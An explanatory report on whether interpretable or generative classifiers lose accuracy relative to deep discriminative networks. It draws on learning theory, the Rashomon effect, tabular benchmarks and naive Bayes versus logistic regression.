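# Do interpretable generative models classify less accurately than deep discriminative networks?

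## Generative, discriminative and interpretable classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. The two main kinds are discriminative and generative. A discriminative classifier is trained only to output the probability of each class given the input, written p(y|x), where x is the input and y the class. A generative classifier models what the inputs of each class look like, p(x|y), and picks the class that best accounts for the input.

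Generative classifiers have a reputation for being easier to interpret but less accurate. The usual example compares the variational autoencoder, a generative model, with the convolutional network, the standard discriminative model for images, and the convolutional network is usually more accurate. It is less clear whether the generative approach itself or the immaturity of its methods causes this gap. The question is also harder to settle because "interpretable" and "cost" each have several meanings.

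Ting (2025) illustrates the two approaches with language identification in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*. To tell German from Portuguese, a discriminative learner needs only some telltale features, perhaps hard consonants for German and nasal sounds for Portuguese. A generative learner learns to speak both languages, which is far more work but lets it recognize that Finnish is neither. The discriminative learner might label Finnish as German or Portuguese with near certainty.

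### Bayes' rule at work

The quantity p(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood, is not yet the probability of a class. Bayes' rule converts it:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

Here p(y) is the prior, which is how common class y is before seeing the input. The denominator sums over all the classes so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). If the priors are equal, it picks the class with the largest likelihood, p(x|y).

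Likelihoods of whole images are usually tiny, so people work with their natural logarithms. Suppose a model gives a photograph a log-likelihood of −5000 under "cat" and −5003 under "dog". With equal priors, this difference of only 3 in 5000 makes the odds in favour of cat e^3, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. Priors can be added on the same logarithmic scale. If dogs were 20 times as common as cats, the dog side would gain the logarithm of 20, which is about 3, and the odds would be even again.

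An error that is the same under both classes, such as one in modelling the wallpaper behind the animal, cancels out when their scores are subtracted and doesn't affect the classification. But if the photograph's score is too low by 5 under "cat" alone, an error of 0.1%, the classification changes. A model can therefore classify images well even if it models them rather poorly, and the reverse is also possible.

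Generative and discriminative classifiers can have the same formula. Ting shows that if the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, Bayes' rule gives exactly the form of logistic regression, a standard discriminative classifier in which the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the input's features. The two classifiers still differ in how they are fitted. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call two classifiers a generative-discriminative pair when both use the same family of models, but one is fitted to maximise the joint probability of inputs and labels and the other to maximise the probability of the labels given the inputs.

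### How each kind of model yields a likelihood

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, then converts the resulting scores into class probabilities that add up to 1. It computes p(y|x) directly, without modeling p(x|y).

A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each input using a few hidden variables. One network, the decoder, gives the probability of the input for any setting of those variables. The true p(x|y) averages over every possible setting, which is too much to compute, so a second network, the encoder, proposes settings that could plausibly have produced the input. These are used to compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average log-probability that the decoder gives the input under the proposed settings, minus a penalty for how far the distribution of proposals is from the hidden variables' prior distribution.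 The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the classifier compares ELBOs across classes. This comparison can be unreliable because the bound may be looser for one class than for another. In the cat and dog example, a difference of 3 in looseness would cancel the lead.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps each input to a point in a space where the distribution is simple. The exact likelihood of an input is the density at that point multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around the input. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) gave each class its own Gaussian in that space, all of the same width. The stretching factor is the same for every class and cancels, so with equal priors the classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest.

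Diffusion models learn to predict the noise added to an image. To classify an image, one adds noise to it, has the network predict that noise under each class label, and chooses the label with the smallest squared error, averaged over many noise levels. With the right weights on the noise levels, this error gives an ELBO. However, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) point out in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* that equal weights give more accurate classification than the weights of the true ELBO. In practice, diffusion classifiers therefore compare a stand-in for the likelihood.

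An autoregressive model cuts the input into a sequence of pieces called tokens and assigns each token a probability given the class and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is p(x|y), which the model computes in a single pass through the network. Text tokens are words or parts of words, and image tokens come from a separate compression network.

Most of these classifiers need a separate calculation for every class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*). The flow with one cloud per class avoids this because it locates the input in a single pass, and measuring the distances to the centres takes little computation.

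### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that anyone who makes this claim should first define interpretability. At least three definitions are relevant to this report.

In one sense, a model is interpretable if its parts are readable, which is called structural interpretability. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might select patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Under a stricter version, a person must be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton thinks most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, and few would suggest that anyone could for one with a thousand.

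Whether a model is interpretable has little to do with whether it is generative. Logistic regression on a handful of named features is discriminative and interpretable. Naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of each feature given the class, is generative and just as interpretable. A large diffusion model is also generative, but people cannot interpret its individual weights. Whether the hidden variables of a VAE are interpretable is disputed. A diffusion classifier that beat every CNN would therefore provide no evidence about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. If a small interpretable generative model lost to a CNN, the result alone could not show whether its interpretability or its generative approach was responsible.

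A generative classifier can also be interpretable through its likelihoods. A discriminative classifier's outputs must add up to 1 whatever the input, but likelihoods need not. Mackowiak and colleagues argue that likelihoods can therefore show whether a decision is uncertain because the image fits both classes or because it fits neither. Suppose ordinary photographs of cats and dogs have log-likelihoods around −5000. One image scores −5000 under both classes, and another scores −9000 under both. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives each class 50% in either case, but only the second image looks unlike the training data. In practice likelihoods are less reliable than this example suggests, since some images unlike the training data also receive high ones.

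People also call a model interpretable when they can compute an explanation after training, such as a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that the output depends on most. Lipton observes that such explanations do not affect predictive performance, because they leave the model unchanged. By this definition, a CNN is interpretable and there is no trade-off with accuracy. However, these explanations can be plausible but misleading, and Mackowiak and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees that they reflect what the network is doing.

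### What "cost" can mean

A generative classifier can be less accurate than a discriminative one for two reasons. Even with unlimited data, the best model in its family may not be good enough (approximation error). Limited data add the error of choosing a model from a finite sample (estimation error). A classifier with higher approximation error can have lower estimation error. Ng and Jordan found that naive Bayes has a higher error than logistic regression when data are unlimited, but can approach its own limit with far fewer examples, so it may be more accurate on a small training set. *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers* (2025), a more recent study of text classifiers, still describes this as the fundamental trade-off between the two approaches.

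A generative classifier may also need far more computation to match a discriminative network's accuracy. The flow of Mackowiak and colleagues takes about twice as much per image as ResNet-50, a standard CNN. Diffusion models need much more. Sudakov and colleagues put a single likelihood estimate at 100 to 250 runs of the network. With a thousand classes and no shortcuts, classifying one image would take at least 100,000 runs, while a CNN needs one.

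Any of these disadvantages could be fundamental or could result from current tooling. Tooling here means everything that can improve while the type of model stays the same: architectures, training objectives, likelihood estimates, training recipes, software and hardware. A fundamental disadvantage would remain however good the tooling became, and establishing one requires a proof. *Discriminative learning can succeed where generative learning fails* proves that there is a learning problem that a discriminative algorithm can solve and no generative algorithm can. The paper uses "generative" narrowly, for algorithms that estimate a separate model for each class. The proof does not show that recognising photographs is such a problem.

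Sudakov and colleagues trained an autoregressive model that can process the tokens of an image in any order. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, it classified 67.0% of the test images correctly using one random order per image. Averaging the log-likelihoods over 20 random orders raised this to 76.9% with the same trained network, but took 20 passes instead of one. So about ten points of the apparent accuracy disadvantage of being generative came from a crude likelihood estimate.

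Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, argue that if a generative model described the data perfectly, training it discriminatively could only make it worse. Any gain from discriminative training must therefore come from a mismatch between the model and the data. A richer model might reduce that mismatch, but requiring readable parts may rule out such a model, and the resulting loss of accuracy is then due to the demand for interpretability.

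### The argument for a trade-off

The classic argument against generative classifiers comes from the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik, whom Ng and Jordan quote as saying that one should solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A model that must describe the whole input uses capacity on detail that is irrelevant to the label. In Ting's example, the inputs of one class cluster around two separate values. A generative model has to learn both peaks, but a discriminative model can ignore them because they do not appear in the class probabilities.

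The class label can make very little difference to how well a generative model scores on images. When Mackowiak and colleagues trained their flow only to model ImageNet pictures, it reached 2.59 bits per dimension, a measure of how compactly a model can encode its inputs. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, that is roughly 390,000 bits. Naming one class out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so even perfect use of the label cannot shorten the description of a picture by more than that on average. A model that ignored the label would be useless as a classifier, yet its likelihood score would be almost as good. Describing grass and sky slightly better, enough to shorten the description by a hundredth of one per cent, would save 39 bits, more than the label could. Chen and colleagues suspect something like this in their own autoregressive classifier, where training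 for likelihood may have left the class information underused.

Bishop and Lasserre built a toy example in which matching the overall shape of the data makes a generative model classify badly. They drew points in the plane from two classes, each forming a horizontally stretched cloud, and labelled only two points of each class. Their model allowed only round clouds. The purely generative fit put its boundary at right angles to the correct one. The purely discriminative fit also did poorly, because it could not use the unlabelled points. A blend of the two gave the best results.

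The argument is strong, but it depends on capacity and data being limited. With the exact p(x|y) for every class, Bayes' rule gives the exact p(y|x), and no classifier can beat that. So if wasted capacity is the only cause of the accuracy gap, the gap should narrow as models and training sets grow. The argument also assumes that we know which details are irrelevant. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a discriminative classifier can satisfy its training objective with a few spurious features that happen to correlate with the label in the training data, whereas a generative classifier has to model both the spurious features and the real ones. For example, if most cats in the training photographs sit on sofas, a classifier that detects sofas will do well on similar photographs but poorly on photographs of cats outdoors.

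## Does requiring interpretability cost accuracy?

Vapnik's argument is about generative models, interpretable or not. A separate claim is that interpretability itself lowers accuracy. Writers on both sides of that dispute reproduce the same chart from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

### The DARPA chart

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) showed the chart to researchers considering applying for DARPA funding. Its vertical axis is prediction accuracy and its horizontal axis is explainability. About fifteen labels for kinds of model are scattered across it, including deep learning, random forests, Bayesian networks and decision trees. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) attributed the pattern to an apparent "inherent tension". The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least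 explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate.

The chart was not based on data. Gunning's slide labels explainability "notional", and Gunning and Aha use the same word for the whole graph. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that neither axis has units and that the figure does not come from any experiment. Even an experiment would require choosing which algorithms to plot. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. Thirty-four years of improvements in tooling would also contribute to that difference.

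The chart also mixes generative models, such as most Bayesian networks, with discriminative ones, such as support vector machines, so it does not separate any accuracy lost by being interpretable from any lost by being generative. DARPA did not think the trade-off was fixed. The same slide includes a "new approach", and the programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

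### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) study how requiring interpretability affects accuracy, without defining interpretability. They start with the set H of classifiers that a learning algorithm can choose from. The classifiers judged interpretable form a subset, H_I. For example, if H contains decision trees of every size, H_I might contain only the shallow ones. If H contains neural networks, H_I might contain only those without hidden layers, which are linear models, or only those for which a panel of people finds the highlighted image regions sensible.

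Write R(h) for the risk of a classifier h, meaning the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I

because every model in H_I is also in H. Whichever interpretable model is best, the unrestricted learner could have chosen it too. Demanding interpretability can therefore leave the approximation error unchanged or raise it, but can never lower it. This much of the DARPA chart is right.

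However, no learner can simply pick the best model, because it sees only a training sample. Suppose it picks the model with the fewest errors on that sample, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. Some models will do better on the sample than they deserve. Let G be the largest gap, for any model in the set, between its error on the sample and its true risk. The reasoning then takes three steps:

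1. The chosen model's risk is at most its training error plus G.
2. Its training error is no higher than the training error of the truly best model, since the learner chose the lowest.
3. The best model's training error is at most its own risk plus G.

Together these give

risk of the learned model ≤ lowest risk in the set + 2G

so the estimation error is at most 2G. Since G is a maximum over all the models in the set, removing models cannot raise it. With fewer candidates, there are fewer chances for a poor model to look good by luck. This lowers the ceiling on the estimation error, or at least doesn't raise it, although the actual estimation error need not follow.

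### When the restricted model wins

Suppose the best interpretable model has a risk of 6%, and estimation error from limited data adds 1 percentage point. The best model in the full set has a risk of only 3%, but estimation error adds 5 points because the learner has more models to choose from. The learned interpretable model then misclassifies 7% of new examples, and the unrestricted one misclassifies 8%.

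More data would reverse this. Dziugaite and colleagues quote a standard result in which the bound on G shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If the estimation errors shrank at that rate, sixteen times as much data would divide them by four:

| Training data | Interpretable subset | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 6% + 1% = 7% | 3% + 5% = 8% |
| 16 times as much | 6% + 0.25% = 6.25% | 3% + 1.25% = 4.25% |

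The two models would be equally accurate at a little under 1.8 times the original sample size. Two people using different sample sizes could therefore run honest experiments on the same problem, with the same two kinds of model, and reach opposite conclusions about whether interpretability reduces accuracy.

In the analysis of Dziugaite and colleagues, whether requiring interpretability lowers accuracy depends on the amount of data relative to the capacity of the full set of models. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in a set can label in every possible way. When the number of examples far exceeds the VC dimension, estimation error is small with or without the restriction to interpretable models, and only approximation error matters. The restriction then lowers accuracy only if the best interpretable model is clearly worse than the best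 model overall. With a moderate amount of data, the restriction may reduce overfitting enough to offset any increase in approximation error. But it may not, because the full set can have a huge VC dimension and still behave like a set with a small one on the data at hand.

The larger set can also have both a more accurate best model and a smaller bound on estimation error. If it contains a nearly perfect model, the bound can shrink inversely with the sample size rather than with its square root. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, the bound for the full set is 100/10,000, or 1%, ignoring constants. If the interpretable subset has a capacity of 25 but no nearly perfect model, its bound is the square root of 25/10,000, or 5%. This case is relevant to photographs, where a good enough classifier could come close to zero error.

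*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) shows how the value of a restriction can depend on the amount of data. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries in a DNA sequence between the parts that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. The dataset comes with logical rules from experts, and the researchers injected rules into the network before training. When they trained on 70% of the data, correct rules raised accuracy from 94.37% to 94.65%. When they trained on only 30%, correct rules raised it from 91.62% to 93.04%, a gain about five times as large. Wrong rules lowered accuracy to 92.42% even with the larger training set. The rules did not make the network easier to read, so the experiment tests the value of prior knowledge and is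 only indirect evidence about interpretability.

### Good interpretable models can be hard to find

An accurate interpretable model may exist even when no efficient algorithm can find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from logic. Suppose a diagnosis applies whenever a patient meets every condition on at least one of three lists, such as "fever and cough and no rash". A person can easily read such a formula. But an older result in learning theory shows that no efficient algorithm can learn these formulas if its output must have the same form, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, and most theorists believe they are different.

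The problem becomes easy if the learner may write the answer in a different form. A patient meets every condition on at least one of the three lists exactly when the patient passes a long series of tests, each requiring at least one of three conditions, one from each list. A learner can start with every possible test and remove each one that a patient with the diagnosis fails. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 conditions, counting each feature and its opposite, and so 40³ = 64,000 possible tests. The result may be a formula with thousands of parts that gives the same diagnoses as the three short lists.

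The readable formula is no less accurate here, so its approximation error is no higher, and it is only harder to find. However, the bound on the number of examples the easier approach needs grows with the cube of the number of features rather than linearly.

Worst cases like this one do not rule out good methods for ordinary problems. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It minimises the training error plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it includes another rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take impossibly long even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them without checking them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find the optimal list, which has three rules and uses only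 age and the number of past crimes. According to Rudin, the list predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

If someone had stopped after a cruder search that found a worse list, the lost accuracy would have been optimisation error, the gap between the best model on the training data and the one the algorithm found. But it would have looked like an effect of requiring interpretability. Better tools can remove this kind of error.

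### What the formal model leaves out

Dziugaite and colleagues call their model simplified. It treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property of a whole classifier, so it can't represent degrees of interpretability, disagreement between readers, or a classifier whose individual predictions are only sometimes clear. The derivation also requires judgements of interpretability to be independent of the training sample, so it fails if people decide what counts as interpretable after seeing how a classifier behaves on that sample. The main results assume a learner that finds the lowest possible training error, which practical algorithms often only approximate.

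The inequality between the two approximation errors holds only if one set of models contains the other, which may not be true for generative classifiers. A particular CNN architecture may not be able to reproduce the class probabilities of a particular VAE, so neither family is simply a restricted version of the other. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which family's best model is better. A clean test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy has to compare a model with a restricted version of itself.

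### Rashomon sets and the Occam dilemma

The theory does not determine how much the restriction raises the approximation error. The increase could be ten percentage points or zero. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it is close to zero for a very large class of problems.

The statistician Leo Breiman invented random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In a 2001 essay, he described an "Occam dilemma", in which accurate prediction generally requires complex models. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

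The same essay gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many quite different models often fit a dataset about equally well. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within some small tolerance of the lowest. If the best model has an error of 20% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set includes every model in the class with an error of up to 21%.

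Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue that accuracy and simplicity need not conflict. The argument begins with noise, meaning that the same recorded features can go with different outcomes. For example, one of two borrowers with identical files may default while the other does not. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models do worse on new data and the analyst switches to a simpler class. Within that class, a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If the Rashomon set, which contains the models that perform about equally well, is big enough to include a whole neighbourhood of functions around a complicated one, it will usually also include simpler functions that are about as accurate, much as any slightly wavy curve has a smoother curve close to it.

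This argument requires enough noise and a class of simple functions that can closely approximate the complex ones. A large Rashomon set is not sufficient on its own, because it could contain a million accurate neural networks, all of them uninterpretable, if no simple function lies near any of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about approximation, which has to be checked for each kind of data.

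Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow, since it seems to have covered only linear models and CART trees. In a linear model, a person's risk of rearrest must rise or fall steadily with age. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so the risk can fall with age and then level off, and people can still read the curve. CART builds a tree using rules of thumb for splitting and pruning, without optimising the tree as a whole. Breiman's B therefore applied only to CART, which may have missed a better tree.

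The best evidence from Breiman's time came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac and published a comment on the essay. Hoadley found that all the models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. Adjusting for particular groups of borrowers did not improve on a single scorecard, which Hoadley nicknamed the Fat Scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier trained on the same data.

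Breiman answered that the Fair Isaac algorithm was an exception, but Rudin replies that it is the norm and points to similar results on newer credit data. In a 2018 competition run by the same company, by then called FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well.

Hoadley's comparison is good because it used the same data for both models and tested them on examples kept out of training. But the neural network is at least 25 years old, and both pieces of evidence concern credit scoring, where people have spent decades working out which characteristics to record. The evidence shows that Breiman's dilemma isn't universal, but not how often it arises. Rudin doesn't claim that it never arises, and the 2025 paper accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

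### Comparisons on tables of data

More recent comparisons cover more datasets. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines as black boxes, and also fitted a linear model and an additive model with a smooth curve for each feature. Eight of their thirteen real datasets are classification tasks, such as detecting spam or diabetes. They randomly split each dataset twenty times, using three quarters for training and the rest for testing, and retuned the black boxes for each split.

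The black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and the linear model 0.883. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black boxes would put 83 in the wrong order, the additive model 100 and the linear model 117. The additive model, which allows curves where the linear model has straight lines, closes half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes.

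Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest of the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. This part of the gap is approximation error, because a sum of separate curves, one per feature, cannot express an interaction. For example, it could not represent alcohol improving a wine's rating only when the acidity is low.

The gap of 0.017 is small but probably real. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap, although they reflect only the random splits and not the choice of datasets. The gap would probably be larger for someone who could pick the best of the four black boxes for each task, because 0.917 is an average over all four. But part of the gap may come from forbidding interactions altogether, and an additive model can include interactions between a few pairs of features and remain fairly readable. Whether the additive model was always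 interpretable is also debatable, since the spam dataset has 57 features and few people could work through 57 curves at once.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a much larger study, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. They tested the seven classifiers among these methods on 79 two-class tasks. They tuned every method separately for each dataset and scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the model flags.

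Billa and colleagues compared seven interpretable methods with one another but included no black box, so their results can't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability. The results do show how much an estimate of that loss could depend on the method chosen to represent interpretability. The explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, had a slight lead, naive Bayes did poorly on most of the datasets, and the other five overlapped too much to rank reliably. A researcher who compared a black box with naive Bayes alone would therefore overestimate the loss. Naive Bayes is also the only generative classifier of the seven, and its poor results can't be due to interpretability, because the other six are interpretable too.

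The study also gives some reason to doubt Rudin's hopes for optimised trees. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary decision trees, limited to a depth of six, with optimal sparse trees found by a search algorithm. On these datasets, the optimal trees were much smaller and therefore easier to read, but they were no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so. They also took about a hundred times as long to train.

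Older studies disagree about whether interpretability reduces accuracy at all. Garouani and colleagues summarise two of them. In a 2011 comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, random forests were more accurate than the best interpretable method, but by less than 5% on average. In a 2022 study of public-policy problems, Bell and colleagues tested explainability on people, for instance by asking them to anticipate a model's output. They found no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

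All these benchmarks hold the data fixed, so they can't measure the gains people get in practice by improving the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included typed trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could follow the interpretable models, and their comments helped the team find errors in the data and refine the problem. Rudin credits this process with larger gains than any choice of algorithm, though this is one researcher's experience and not a controlled comparison.

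### Why tables do not settle the matter for images

Rudin's 2018 claim that simple and complex models usually perform alike is explicitly about data with meaningful features. In a table, a column such as age or number of past arrests is meaningful because somebody decided it was worth recording. Much of the work of representing the problem is therefore done before any learning begins.

A pixel has no comparable meaning. The one in row 100, column 100 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and a sofa in the next. An additive model could give each pixel its own curve, but it could not detect even an edge, which is a contrast between neighbouring pixels. No sum of separate curves can pick out both light-to-dark and dark-to-light pairs while ignoring two equal pixels. Leaving out interactions lowered AUC by 0.017 on tables, but in an image they carry nearly all the useful information. Useful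 features have to be found before a readable model can work with them, and in a deep network the hidden layers find them.

The argument from noise is also weaker for images. Rudin points out that a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, whereas two people with identical credit files can have different outcomes. Image labels have some noise, since a photograph may show both a chair and a table but have only one label. But a classifier can get much closer to perfect accuracy on photographs than on loan defaults, and fewer models will be about as accurate as the best. This removes one reason to expect interpretable models to match the best accuracy, though a simple, accurate model might still exist.

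A test on images must first define interpretability, since a short list of pixels would not help anyone understand a prediction. One option is the concept bottleneck network, which predicts named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. This is a restriction in the sense of Dziugaite and colleagues. If the network passes on only yes-or-no answers to ten concepts, it can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions, and it must give the same label to any two birds that share one. If the concepts leave out what separates two species, more data won't help the network tell them apart. Passing on probabilities instead lets more information through, but then the number for "red wing" may carry information unrelated to wings.

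A prototype network is a different compromise. Chen, Li and colleagues, whose work Rudin describes, add a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of the training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head or feathers of a particular blue jay. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and scores each class by a weighted sum of the similarities. A person can see which matching parts produced the decision, and these matches, unlike a saliency map, are part of the calculation.

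This design allows the clean comparison, because the same network can be trained with and without the prototype layer, and both versions are discriminative. Rudin reports that the prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they came from, even though the training tricks that help ordinary networks did not yet exist for them. This is evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy. But Rudin gives no figures, so a loss of one or two percentage points could count as "about as accurate". The restriction is also mild, because the early layers still turn the image into features that nobody can read, and the similarity score depends on those features. A person can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another's, but not what made them similar.

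Explanations can sometimes even raise accuracy on images. A presentation published by the National Academies gives results for Guided Zoom, a 2019 method by Bargal and colleagues that checks whether a network based its first predictions on the right parts of the image before choosing a final answer. With the CNN ResNet-101, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. But Guided Zoom adds a second look at the image without making the network itself any easier to interpret.

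## Does modelling the input cost accuracy in theory?

In principle, modelling the input does not reduce accuracy. Requiring the model to have readable parts, by contrast, can only shrink the set of models a learner may choose from.

### A perfect model loses nothing

Suppose 70% of the photographs that look exactly like a certain blurry one show cats and 30% show dogs. A classifier that answers "cat" is wrong on 30% of them, which is the lowest error rate possible for this input. In general, no classifier can do better than choose the most probable class for each input, and the error rate of this strategy is called the Bayes error. A generative classifier with the exact p(x|y) and exact priors gets the exact p(y|x) from Bayes' rule, so it always chooses the most probable class and reaches the Bayes error.

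A slightly wrong model loses only a little accuracy. By a standard theorem for two classes, if the estimated class probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average, the error rate is at most 4 points above the Bayes error. The loss is usually smaller, because a wrong estimate matters only when it is on the opposite side of 50% from the true probability. Estimating 95% for the blurry photograph instead of 70% doesn't change the predicted class. If the true probability were 51% and the estimate 49%, the classifier would choose the less likely class, but it would be wrong on 51% of such inputs instead of 49%.

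Errors that are the same for every class cancel out, however large they are. Li, Kumar and Pathak give an extreme case in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. If someone mixed the same large amount of an unrelated distribution, such as television static, into a good model of every class, nearly every picture the models generated would be static, but with equal priors the classes would still rank in the same order for every input.

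Any loss of accuracy in a generative classifier must therefore come from a wrong model, limited data or imperfect training. Training can be imperfect, for example, because a VAE's bound is loose or because the label has little effect on the objective. Most of the theory concerns wrong models and limited data.

### The cost of a wrong model

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, which can lead it to the wrong answer. Suppose a spam filter examines an email that contains the word "prize", which is three times as common in spam as in genuine mail. The sender is in the user's address book, which is four times as common for genuine mail as for spam. Spam and genuine mail are equally common overall. The column for "prize" appears twice because of a database error.

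The second column adds no information, so the true odds in favour of spam are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. The email is probably genuine. Naive Bayes counts the word twice and gets 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, so it labels the email as spam. More data would not reduce this approximation error, because naive Bayes already has each ratio right and would still multiply by 3 twice after a million emails.

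Logistic regression can avoid the mistake using the same form of formula. Both classifiers add up weights on a logarithmic scale, where 3 to 1 is 1.10 and 4 to 1 is 1.39. Naive Bayes gives each copy of "prize" its full weight, so the total is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.39 = 0.81, and a positive total means spam. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can give each copy 0.55, which makes the total −0.29 and the classification genuine.

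The independence assumption causes the error, not the modelling of the input. A generative model that captured how the two columns vary together would also get 0.75. Even naive Bayes gives the wrong label only when the evidence for genuine mail is between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, where it labels an email as spam although it is more likely to be genuine. Outside that range it labels the email correctly, even though its probabilities are wrong.

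Bishop and Lasserre give a general explanation of why discriminative training helps when the model is wrong. Their model has two sets of parameters, one for the class probabilities p(y|x) and one for the inputs p(x). Generative training forces the two sets to be equal, while discriminative training lets them differ. In the spam example, the parameters that best describe each column on its own are not the ones that best separate the classes, so the extra freedom helps. If the model were correct, that freedom would only add estimation error.

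### Why naive Bayes can learn faster

Ng and Jordan analysed this trade-off for naive Bayes and logistic regression. With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. In their analysis, logistic regression chooses the linear classifier with the fewest training errors, so with enough data it approaches the accuracy of the best linear classifier. Their version of naive Bayes is also a linear classifier, so it cannot beat the best one. This argument does not give the size of the difference, which may be zero.

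Naive Bayes has an advantage when data is limited. The number of examples that logistic regression needs to get close to the accuracy it would reach with unlimited data grows, at worst, in proportion to n, the number of input features. For naive Bayes, under certain conditions, that number grows only with the logarithm of n.

Naive Bayes estimates each of its numbers separately, by counting. To learn how common "prize" is in spam, it divides the number of spam emails containing the word by the total number of spam emails. The chance that such an estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Adding features creates more chances for some estimate to be off, but relatively few extra examples make up for that. With 100 yes-or-no features and two classes, there are 200 estimates. The bound that Ng and Jordan use guarantees, with 95% confidence, that all of them are within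 0.1 of the truth after about 450 examples per class. With 10,000 features, about 680 examples per class are enough.

But accurate estimates do not guarantee accurate predictions, because the classifier adds up n terms, each slightly wrong, and the total error can grow in proportion to n. An input whose score is close to zero could then get a score with the wrong sign. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that few inputs have scores close to zero relative to n. They also assume that neither class is too rare and, for yes-or-no features, that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent in either class.

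The assumption about scores is reasonable if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class. The average score then grows in proportion to n, as the error does. If the features are also independent within each class, the spread of the scores grows only with the square root of n, so very few inputs have scores near zero. If the features depend strongly on one another, the spread can grow as fast as the average, and the guarantee may fail. It may also fail if only a few of 10,000 features are informative, since small errors in the thousands of useless features could together outweigh the information in those few.

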